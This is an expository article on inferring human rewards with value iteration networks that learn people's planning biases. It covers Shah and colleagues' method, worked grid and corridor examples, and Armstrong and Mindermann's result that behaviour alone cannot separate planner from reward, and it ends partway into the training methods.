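# Differentiable planners as learned models of human suboptimality in reward inference

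## Inferring rewards from people who plan imperfectly

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Machine learning researchers mostly approach it through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The reward function assigns each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A navigation service could use IRL to learn which roads drivers prefer, without anyone having to write the preferences down. All such methods also need a model of how people act on what they want. Most fix that model in advance and assume that people choose optimally, or optimally except for random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and methods that don't account for them tend to treat them as evidence of what people want.

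One response is to learn the model of the person from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to plan like a demonstrator (the person or simulated agent being observed), errors included. They then searched for the reward function that makes the network act as the demonstrator did. Such a network is called a differentiable planner because its behaviour changes smoothly, and in a way that can be computed, with its parameters and the reward function it receives. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can therefore adjust either one.

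### Planning on a grid

Shah and colleagues put their demonstrators on a grid where a few squares carry a positive or negative reward. On each turn the demonstrator steps in one of four directions or stays put, and a step sometimes carries it sideways instead. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with the set of states S (here the squares), the set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward function r(s, a), and the horizon H, the number of turns over which the demonstrator plans. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In reward inference, r is unknown, and the other four items make up the world model, w, which the program is given.

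A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every turn of delay. A Q-value attaches the same sort of total to a single action: Q(s, a) is what the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. These optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

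Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Value iteration, the textbook algorithm for small problems, starts with zeros everywhere and recomputes the right-hand side again and again.

Suppose a demonstrator tries to step east from an empty square. With probability 0.8 they reach a square from which the best attainable total is 10. With probability 0.1 they slip north to a square where that total is 0, and with probability 0.1 they slip south to one where it is −20. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of the step is 0.9 × (8 + 0 − 2) = 5.4. If a detour has a Q-value of 6, an optimal demonstrator takes it.

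### The two usual assumptions

Reward inference runs this calculation backwards. Given the world model and the demonstrator's policy, the program must find the reward function that explains the policy. To do so, it needs an assumed planner, a rule fixed in advance for how rewards turn into actions. The simplest rule is that the demonstrator is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q-value. This rule is brittle, because one mistake can rule out every sensible reward function. It is also too permissive, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

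The other common choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a).

Under the Boltzmann rule, if two actions have Q-values of 3 and 2, the demonstrator takes the better one about 73% of the time. Many versions multiply Q by a parameter β. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) still lists this rule among the most common in the field. Cognitive scientists have used a similar idea to explain how people infer one another's goals from their actions. Baker (2009) modelled this inference as the Bayesian inversion of a planner that is approximately rational given its beliefs.

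A closely related model applies the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The two rules can assign different probabilities to the same path. In the paper's example, three equally good paths join two points, and two of them share a first turn. The path rule gives each path a probability of one third, whereas the action rule gives half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others.

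### Why noise cannot stand in for a bias

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Anyone would conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Psychologists call this systematic error the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish both academic and other tasks, but did not underestimate other people's completion times in the same way.

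Suppose a Boltzmann model is used to explain an error like this. For each of ten papers, an early start is worth 3 to the student and a late start 2, but the student starts late every time. Under the true rewards, with β = 1, each late start has a probability of about 0.27, and ten in a row have a probability of about two in a million. If the rewards are swapped, so that the student prefers starting late, the same ten choices have a probability of about 4%. The choices are therefore about 22,000 times more likely under the false rewards than under the true ones. Assuming more noise does not solve the problem. Even at β = 0, where the model chooses at random, ten late starts have a probability of one in 1,024, still far below 4%. A Boltzmann planner can make a worse action fairly likely but never more likely than a better one, so it cannot represent a systematic bias, which is a tendency to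 take the worse action more often than not. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah compared the noise explanation to a coin that comes up tails every time the person is in that situation.

In a 2017 essay on misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one), Steinhardt and Evans ran an inference of this kind on Alice, a simulated procrastinator. She has nine days to finish a tedious task, and doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing, but Alice waits until the last day. Under a model in which she plans optimally except for an unknown amount of noise, six days of waiting made it nearly certain that she valued the finished task at less than 1 unit. When she did finish, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the only remaining explanation was that her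 choices were very noisy and so carried little information. A second model, which allowed for Alice overweighting the near future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

Naming a specific bias therefore helps if it is the right one, but can do harm of its own if it is wrong. Shah and colleagues return to the student and suppose that a program attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards. The program might then infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

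Boltzmann rationality still has some merit as a default. Filan argued to Shah that an observer who does not know how people go wrong should pick the model that assumes least, and Shah mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions higher, and the Boltzmann rule does both. But Shah expected it to need more data than a model with the correct biases, and probably to infer the wrong reward when the demonstrator's mistakes are systematic.

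### The planner as a function

What the student's case calls for is a place to put the error other than the reward function. Shah and colleagues write the demonstrator's planner as a function D that takes a world model and a reward function and returns a policy:

D(w, r) = π.

Optimal choice is one such function, and Boltzmann-rational choice is another. Two students may face the same calendar and want the finished paper equally, yet start on different days. Since w and r are the same for both, the students must differ in D. On this account, a bias is a property of D. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also put all of a person's rationality and irrationality into a planner, and they prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward function.

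If D is known, reward inference means finding the r for which D(w, r) matches the observed policy. The planning errors that D models then explain the missed deadline, so r can still assign a high reward to a finished paper. A helper with that r can plan properly and do better than the student did.

One objection is that D receives the true world model as input, while many human errors are errors of belief. Filan raised it, doubting that people carry an exact model of the world in their heads and only go wrong afterwards. Shah answered that D can be seen as first turning the true world model into a false one and then planning in it. Formally, this works for any distortion that stays the same from task to task. It works less well for errors that depend on a person's recent experience, such as the tendency to judge recent events more probable, because D does not take the person's history as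 input. Shah and colleagues left that sort of bias out of their simulations because they judged it too dependent on context to carry over to a grid in any obvious way.

### Five biases

The biases they did simulate are simple changes to value iteration. Two of them concern time, including hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. If both are delayed by another 30 days, the order reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts as about $3.44 and $100 after 30 days counts as about $3.23. A person who discounts like this will make plans and later want to drop them.

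The naive hyperbolic discounter plans as if its future self will weigh things as it does today, while the sophisticated one predicts its own change of mind and plans around it. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. With k = 1, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the plan looks worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. The naive discounter buys the membership and never exercises, while the sophisticated one foresees this and does not buy. On the grid, the naive demonstrator sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way. The sophisticated demonstrator takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid the small reward.

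Overconfidence and underconfidence distort the transition probabilities inside the planner. An overconfident demonstrator overestimates the probability of an action's most likely result. In the earlier example, if it believes a step east succeeds with probability 0.95 and splits the rest evenly between the two slips, the step's Q-value rises from 5.4 to 8.1 (holding the values of the next squares fixed). It therefore walks past the penalty, where an optimal demonstrator would take the detour worth 6. An underconfident demonstrator underestimates the same probability. If it believes the step succeeds with probability 0.6, the Q-value is only 1.8, and even a detour worth 4 looks better.

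Myopia is planning over too short a horizon. A myopic demonstrator goes to a nearby reward when the largest one lies beyond the steps it considers. Skalse and Abate treat this as another discount rule, in which rewards count fully up to some number of steps and not at all after that.

### The debate up to 2018

The idea of learning D came out of a disagreement about how much the error model matters. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) treated imperfection as noise in the data, which worked well for their purpose. They fitted their model to taxi trips around Pittsburgh, and on withheld trips its most likely route matched 79% of the distance drivers actually covered, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. In a 2015 essay, Christiano granted that simple error models do well enough in narrow domains like driving, but argued that for a system meant to outdo people the error model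 is "the main affair", because it determines which parts of human behaviour the system should discard. A perfectly accurate model of a person yields only a perfect mimic, so predictive accuracy cannot be the guide. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built particular biases into the planner and inferred their strength together with the preferences. When an agent ate at a donut shop on two occasions out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third, their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. That probability is barely better than even, though the 120 people they asked about similar episodes also favoured explanations in terms of temptation. Their method requires someone to list the candidate biases beforehand, and Shah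 and colleagues thought it hopeless to know exactly which ones a real person has. A learned D needs no such list, but Christiano's objection still applies, because a network trained only to reproduce behaviour cannot tell a mistake from a preference unless its designers add some further assumption about the demonstrator.

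## How a value iteration network plans and how it can represent a bias

A program that learns the planner D searches a family of functions, and that family determines which biases the program can find. Shah and colleagues chose the value iteration network (VIN), which Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) had introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* to find routes on unfamiliar maps. The layers of a VIN approximate value iteration, so a small example of the exact algorithm comes first.

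### Value iteration in a corridor

With V₀ = 0 in every state, iteration k of the algorithm computes a Q-value for every action and keeps the best one:

Qₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Vₖ(s) = max Qₖ(s, a), with the maximum over the actions a.

Vₖ(s) is the most reward that a demonstrator in state s can expect to collect in k steps. As k grows, the values converge, and choosing the action with the highest Q-value becomes optimal.

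As an example, a demonstrator starts in cell 3 of a seven-cell corridor and can step left, step right or stay put each turn. Each turn spent in cell 1 earns a reward of 1, each turn in cell 7 earns 3, and the other cells earn nothing. Every step succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

After one iteration, the value of each cell is its own reward, and values then spread by one cell per iteration. By the third iteration, the small reward has reached cell 3 and the large one cell 5, but cell 4 still has a value of 0. In the fourth iteration, a step left from cell 3 therefore has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.54, and a step right has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0 = 0. By the sixth iteration, the step right has the higher Q-value.

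| Iterations | Step left from cell 3 | Step right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 2.79 | 3.74 |
| No limit | 15.94 | 19.68 |

With five iterations, the plan can reach the large reward in cell 7 but has time to spend only one time step there, so moving left still has the higher value. A demonstrator who stops at four or five iterations is myopic and chooses the small reward. With no limit on iterations, even moving left is worth 15.94, because the best plan afterwards is to turn round and go to cell 7.

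### From the algorithm to the network

Tamar and colleagues noticed that, on a grid, each step of value iteration has the same form as two standard operations of image-processing networks. A convolution slides a small table of weights, the kernel, across an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest of several numbers. A value iteration network (VIN) treats the grid as an image with one pixel per square.

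1. It starts from a reward map R, with one number for each square.
2. For each action, a 3 × 3 kernel combines the rewards and current values of a square and its eight neighbours into a Q-value. Three by three is enough because a single step reaches only a neighbouring square.
3. The network takes the maximum over the actions, which gives a new map of values.
4. It feeds this map back into step 2 together with R, and repeats the cycle K times with the same kernels.
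5. It reads off the Q-values of the square where the demonstrator stands, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

In symbols, with c for a square and d for one of the nine offsets from it,

Qₖ(c, a) = Σ [ Wᴿ(a, d) R(c + d) + Wⱽ(a, d) Vₖ₋₁(c + d) ]

Vₖ(c) = max Qₖ(c, a)

P(a | c) ∝ exp Σ U(a, b) Q_K(c, b).

The first line sums over d, and the sum in the last line is over the action channels b. Training sets the weights Wᴿ, Wⱽ and U. The weights Wⱽ act as discounted transition probabilities, γT. In the corridor, the kernel for a step left has 0.9 on the left-hand neighbour and zeros elsewhere, and Wᴿ has a 1 on the square itself. These weights make the network reproduce the table above exactly. If U passes each Q-value through unchanged, the last line is the Boltzmann rule. Larger entries in U make the choices less noisy.

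Training does not force a network to use such tidy weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that a VIN's kernel entries need not be probabilities or add up to one. Rewards and values also pass through separate kernels, although in exact value iteration the same transition probabilities govern both. Tamar and colleagues gave their network ten action channels for a task with eight possible moves. A network can therefore imitate a biased planner very closely without having any single weight that an engineer could identify as the bias.

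The reward map R also means something different in the two papers. In Tamar and colleagues' network, the first layers compute R from a picture of the obstacles and the goal. Shah and colleagues feed in the reward function along with the world model, and the first layers turn it into a proxy reward for the planning loop. Shah and colleagues want to recover the input reward function, not the proxy.

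In his interview with Filan, Shah recalled that his network was learning so badly that he worked out by hand which weights would make it optimal. He found that no weights could do so until he added another convolutional layer to the part that handles the reward. With that layer, the trained network also improved a great deal. Shah said he did not keep the hand-derived weights because they gave the right policy but poor Q-values, for instance 3.3 for the correct action and 3.25 for a wrong one. The Boltzmann rule makes those two actions almost equally likely.

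### Planning and reacting

Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two networks they call reactive, which learn to map states straight to actions. All three networks trained on the shortest paths through 5,000 grids with random obstacles and then had to reach the goal on new grids. On 8 × 8 grids, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. On 28 × 28 grids, the VIN still succeeded 97% of the time, but the reactive networks only 74% and 77%. The better reactive network mispredicted fewer individual moves than the VIN on the 28 × 28 grids (9% against 11%), so accuracy on individual moves was a poor guide to whether a network had learned to plan.

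Reward inference also needs a planner because a network that takes only the state as input can copy a demonstrator perfectly and still contain no reward to recover. It has no reward input that could be changed to predict what the demonstrator would have done under a different reward. A reactive network could take the reward map as an extra input, and gradients would reach it, but inference relies on the network's predictions for reward maps that were not in its training data, and the reactive networks generalised poorly to new maps.

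It is less clear whether the planner should imitate value iteration so closely. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) replaced the maximum with a standard memory unit. After training on 10,000 mazes, their network found optimal paths from 97.8% of positions in 15 × 15 mazes, compared with 90.3% for the VIN. The gap was widest with the least training data, where a built-in planning structure should help most. They suggest that the VIN's difficulties in training may hide any benefit from its structure.

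### Two uses of the gradient

Every operation in a VIN is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in any weight or reward affects the action probabilities. It can then adjust the weights or rewards to reduce the mismatch between the network's policy and the demonstrator's. The program learns how the demonstrator plans by changing the weights while holding the rewards fixed. To infer what the demonstrator wants, it changes the rewards and keeps the weights fixed. The training method determines when to do each.

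Suppose a program currently models the demonstrator in the corridor as the six-iteration planner, with rewards of 1 at cell 1 and 3 at cell 7, and then observes the demonstrator step left from cell 3. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the model gives probabilities of 0.25 for left, 0.64 for right and 0.11 for staying. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the rewards, with the weights fixed, lowers the reward at cell 7 to 2.92 and raises the reward at cell 1 to 1.19. More such steps soon make left the most probable action.

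With the rewards held at 1 and 3, lowering the 0.9 in the kernel for a step right below about 0.84 also makes left the better choice. The planner then behaves as if each step right carried at least a 7% chance of ending the task with nothing. The same step left could therefore reflect either a weaker desire for the reward on the right or a fear of stepping right.

The maximum causes a technical difficulty. A gradient passes back only through the winning action, so the rewards along a losing route get no signal from that point, and at a tie the derivative does not exist. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

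max(q₁, …, qₙ) ≈ (1/m) log Σ exp(m qᵢ),

which approaches the true maximum as m grows. For the three six-iteration Q-values at cell 3 (2.79, 3.74 and 1.98) it gives 4.18 with m = 1, and 3.74 with m = 10. The derivative of a state's value with respect to a reward is then a weighted average of the derivatives of its Q-values, and the program can compute it iteration by iteration, alongside the values themselves. Li and colleagues apply this to ordinary value iteration with known transition probabilities. Inferring rewards by gradient descent therefore does not require a trained network, provided someone already knows how the demonstrator plans.

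### Running the corridor backwards

The corridor also shows how much depends on K. Suppose an observer knows that the reward at cell 1 is 1 but doesn't know the reward x at cell 7, and sees the demonstrator step left from cell 3.

If the observer assumes a planner with no limit on its horizon, a reward of 1 on every turn adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going to cell 1 and staying there is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Going to cell 7 and staying there is worth 0.9⁴ × 10x = 6.56x. An optimal demonstrator goes left only if x is below 8.1/6.56, or about 1.23, and the observer infers this limit on x after seeing the demonstrator go left. If the demonstrator is myopic and x is 3, the observer underestimates the far reward by more than half.

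An observer who assumes the four-iteration planner instead learns nothing about x from the step left, because the Q-value of a step right is 0 whatever x is. The gradient with respect to x is exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves x at its starting guess. That is the right response to this one choice, but anyone who later plans with the inferred rewards may not know that the best cell is at the far end.

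More observations help only to a limited extent. From cell 4 both ends are three steps away, so the four-iteration demonstrator goes right whenever x is above 1. A demonstrator with no limit on its horizon and an x between 1 and 1.23 also goes right from cell 4 and left from cell 3. The two demonstrators choose the same action in all seven cells, so unless we know x, we cannot tell a short-sighted demonstrator who values cell 7 at 3 from a far-sighted one who values it at 1.1 by watching them in this corridor.

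### Where a bias can sit

The network can represent overconfidence or underconfidence in its kernels. In the earlier example of a step east, an accurate planner's kernel contains the true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, each multiplied by γ = 0.9. The kernel of the overconfident demonstrator, who believed the step would succeed with probability 0.95, puts too little weight on slipping, and the underconfident demonstrator's kernel puts too much.

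| Planner | Weight on east | Weight on north | Weight on south | Q-value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| Overconfident | 0.855 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 8.1 |
| Underconfident | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

Because the network applies the same kernel in every iteration, the error compounds over a route. A demonstrator who must take five such steps beside a penalty has a 33% chance of never slipping, but an overconfident demonstrator plans as if the chance were 77%.

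Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model each of several biases as a change to a single term of the value iteration update, which makes it easier to judge where each would go in a VIN. For the illusion of control, they raise every transition probability to a power n and rescale the results to sum to one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) uses the same form. With n = 2, the success probability of 0.8 becomes 0.97. As n grows, the demonstrator plans as if nothing could go wrong, and as n approaches zero, the demonstrator treats all possible outcomes as equally likely.

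They model myopia either by lowering γ or by stopping after a fixed number of updates. In a VIN, a lower γ means smaller entries in Wⱽ, which gradient descent can find, but the number of updates is K, which the designer sets before training. The two kinds of myopia can lead to the same choice in one case and different choices in another. With γ = 0.5 and no limit on the horizon, a demonstrator in cell 3 prefers a reward of 1 on the left to a reward of 3 on the right, as the four-iteration planner does. If the reward on the right is raised to 10, this demonstrator goes right, but the four-iteration planner still goes left. A VIN with a large K can therefore imitate a sharp planning horizon only roughly if it can only shrink the weights.

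The final layer can represent random mistakes, because U controls how strongly the choice depends on the Q-values. This covers a demonstrator who plans as if every later choice will be the best one but then makes mistakes when acting. Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann planner also accounts for its own future errors, so representing it would require replacing the maximum inside the loop with a softer operation. The layers before the loop could represent loss aversion by shrinking gains and magnifying losses. But Chan and colleagues note that planning with distorted rewards is equivalent to planning correctly for a different reward function, so even a perfect fit could not show whether the demonstrator misjudges losses or really dislikes them that much.

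### What the network represents poorly

Shah told Filan that his networks probably could not compute the simulated biases exactly but would come "very, very close". He offered this as a general expectation about neural networks, not a result he had measured for each bias. The structure of a VIN suggests that it would approximate some biases less closely than others.

A VIN uses the same kernels everywhere on the grid, which limits how it can represent walls. A step into a wall fails, but the kernel for a step east puts the same weight on the eastern square whether or not it contains a wall. The network has to give walls a low reward instead, and Tamar and colleagues found that theirs did so. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that a VIN trained on 4,000 mazes still scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a permitted move in 24.6%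 of positions. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) adds that a penalty large enough to deter a shortcut through a wall on a small map may be too small on a larger one, where the way round is longer.

For the same reason, a VIN is not well suited to representing a bias that depends on location, such as overconfidence only on icy ground. It also doesn't learn overconfidence as a rule that it can apply to new conditions. Shah and colleagues used the same slip probabilities in all their environments, and the kernels learned a distorted version of those particular numbers. If the ground became more slippery, an overconfident person would probably still adjust somewhat, but the kernel would not change.

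Optimism is even harder to represent, because the distortion depends on the values of the possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value), where ω sets the strength of the optimism, and then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the example of the step east, with totals of 10 ahead, 0 to the north and −20 to the south, an optimist with ω = 0.1 raises the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.94. If the 10 and the −20 are swapped, the same optimist expects to slip south, to the good outcome, with probability 0.51, and no fixed kernel can produce both beliefs.

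Long routes are a problem when K is small. Tamar and colleagues note that a goal L steps away needs at least L iterations, since otherwise no information about it reaches the demonstrator's square. The corridor needs one more, because a cell's reward counts only for a turn spent there. In Lee and colleagues' 15 × 15 mazes, a VIN with 3 × 3 kernels found optimal paths from 55.6% of positions with 5 iterations and from 93.4% with 20. With 30 the figure fell to 71.2%, so adding iterations does not reliably help. They also found VINs unstable to train in general. Later designs go much deeper, with Wang and colleagues using up to 5,000 layers.

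Shah and colleagues used 10 iterations on 14 × 14 grids, where opposite corners are at least 26 steps apart. Shah thought this was too few for exact optimal planning. The network's design therefore made it somewhat myopic, whoever the demonstrator was, and like the four-iteration planner, it could not account for rewards that were too far away.

Preferences that change over time fit the architecture worst. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns count for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of their value, so the first turn of delay multiplies a reward by 1/2, the second by 2/3 and the third by 3/4. A VIN with shared kernels applies the same factor every turn. If that factor is 1/2, a reward two turns away counts for 1/4 instead of 1/3. Chan and colleagues write a hyperbolic discounter as a single repeated update, but that update divides by a term containing the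 next value. A convolution can't do this because it can only add and multiply by fixed weights.

Using a separate kernel for each iteration would allow a different discount factor at each delay, which is all that a naive discounter's plan requires. Tamar and colleagues tried separate kernels to see whether sharing them mattered. Without sharing, the success rate on 16 × 16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data, from 98.2% to 91.9%.

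Even separate kernels would not be enough for the sophisticated discounter. In Evans and colleagues' equations, the value of an action depends on the delay d as well as on the state:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here U(s, a) is the immediate utility of the action and a′ is the next action that the planner expects to take. A naive planner predicts a′ using the discounts that apply at delay d + 1. A sophisticated planner predicts a′ as if the delay were zero, but still evaluates the result from today's standpoint. In the gym example, the sophisticated planner predicts that it will skip the exercise because −16 + 15 = −1, although exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 from today's standpoint. It therefore needs one number to predict the choice and another to evaluate the consequences, whereas the maximum in a VIN uses a single number for both.

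## Separating planner from reward: the assumptions and two training methods

Christiano objects that behaviour alone does not separate mistakes from preferences. This would be a problem even for a network that could represent every human bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how serious it is.

### Every reward function fits some planner

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the world model and the person's complete policy π, so watching the person for longer would add no information. A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if the planner returns π when given that reward function. For any policy π and any reward function r, there is a planner D with D(r) = π (the world model is fixed here, so the notation omits it). The constant planner, which returns π for every reward function, is enough to prove this.

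Suppose a demonstrator in the seven-cell corridor walks right from every cell and then stays in cell 7. The constant planner for this policy is "walk right". Under that planner, cell 7 could be worth 3, 0 or −3, because the demonstrator would go there anyway.

A second false explanation is more harmful. If a demonstrator maximises r, a planner that minimises its reward produces the same policy when given −r. A program that accepts this explanation models the demonstrator as always choosing the worst actions for its own reward. If the program then plans well for −r on the demonstrator's behalf, it brings about the worst outcome it can. In the corridor, it would treat cells 1 and 7 as penalties and avoid both.

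Opposite motives can both plausibly explain the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may have gone by the odds, expected to win, and wanted the money, or she may have gone by Bob's confidence, expected to lose, and wanted to flatter him. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and her call is consistent with both. Someone who could read the algorithm Alice runs might be able to tell which motive she has, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest.

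Economists know a milder form of the problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that assume people are rational and then try to infer their rewards, beliefs and discount factor. By their count, a task the size of the corridor, with seven states and three actions, has 162 unknown numbers, while a complete policy supplies only 14. Even when the beliefs and the discount factor are known, the reward function

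r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r for any function h of the state. More observation can resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer who sees the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can recover the rewards up to a constant. It does not help against the false planner, because minimising −r gives the same policy as maximising r in every environment.

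Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function it cannot rule out gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable total reward.

### Why simplicity does not rule them out

A preference for simple hypotheses usually undermines results like this, and a planner that minimises −r sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

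Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns the shortest pair compatible with the policy into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that program into the constant planner with a reward of zero everywhere. This false pair is therefore only a few instructions longer than the shortest pair. The same holds for a greedy planner, which looks only at immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Negating both the planner and the reward function in a true pair takes little more than two minus signs.

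Several fixes also fail. Counting running time along with program length does not rule out the constant planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help, since the constant planner can be paired with the simplest possible reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy planner. If the planner and reward function must be about equally complex, a planner can still act as the constant planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

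Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is much longer than the false ones. It has to encode details such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture. A long description can be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair slightly. But the true pair would be only a few instructions shorter than its negation, and the exact count depends on the programming language, so the difference is too small to rely on when a person's interests are at stake.

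In their view, a normative assumption is missing. This is a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive it from observation alone. People agree fairly often about one another's mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Three assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator uses the same planner in environments that are similar enough. They also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the program is given the rewards for some of the tasks.

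**The same planner across similar tasks.** This assumption is meant to exclude a planner that changes arbitrarily between tasks. When Filan asked what "the same" means, Shah said he could not define it formally. A planner containing a list of environments with a separate policy for each would technically still be a single planner, so the assumption also requires the planner to be simple or reasonable. Shah compared this to the problem of induction, where someone also has to rule out strange hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far. In the code, the assumption amounts to using one neural network for every task, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

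Shah and colleagues conclude that assuming the planner is consistent across tasks is not enough by itself, because a planner that always minimises its reward is just as consistent as one that always maximises it. A small network may lack the capacity to store thousands of separate policies, but it can easily apply the same wrong rule to every task.

The assumption is also doubtful as a description of people. Shah and colleagues call it strong, because people may have rules of thumb that apply only in particular domains. Suppose the student from the earlier example starts nine papers out of ten late but nine errands out of ten on time, although early starts are equally valuable for both. If the world models of papers and errands look alike, a single planner trained on equal numbers of each does best by predicting a late start half the time. The program then attributes the remaining difference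 to the rewards, and infers that the student likes starting papers late and is unusually keen on errands. If the world model says which tasks are papers, the network can learn both habits, but with more such labels it can come closer to a list of separate policies.

Filan and Shah discussed a similar case, a person who puts on a seatbelt but eats cake. A program that assumes optimal planning in both situations might infer that the person minds dying in a crash but not dying from the effects of eating cake. Shah pointed out that one can always explain such differences by adding distinctions to the reward function. A program that allows for short-sightedness about food could instead infer that the person wants a long life. Filan objected that people can care about their health and still reasonably eat some cake. The two observations alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is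 right.

**Assuming that the planner is close to optimal** excludes the planner that minimises −r, provided that "close" refers to how the planner responds to rewards in general, not just to the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant planner with zero reward has no regret, since every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. The greedy planner, paired with a reward for whatever the person does, has none either. Both plan poorly only for other reward functions, such as one with a single reward far away.

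The assumption also rules out the correct explanation of people who plan badly. The myopic demonstrator in the corridor starts in cell 3, goes left to the reward of 1 and stays there. This earns a discounted total of 8.1, about 41% of the 19.68 that the best plan earns. A program that assumes a nearly optimal planner will tend to fit this behavior by lowering its estimate of the reward at cell 7.

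**Known rewards for some tasks.** If the program is given that cell 7 is worth 3 and the demonstrator walks there, it can reject a planner that minimises reward. It can also reject the constant planner if the demonstrator acts differently under different rewards in the same corridor. Known rewards constrain the planner only on their own tasks, so the program can use it on other tasks only by assuming that the planner stays the same. If the tasks with known rewards take three steps and the others take thirty, a demonstrator who looks five steps ahead will seem optimal during training and short-sighted afterwards.

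### The two methods

Both methods use the same measure of mismatch, the cross-entropy loss. Let f_θ be the planner network with weights θ. For tasks i with world models wᵢ, reward functions rᵢ and observed policies πᵢ, the loss is

L = − Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) log f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ)(a | s).

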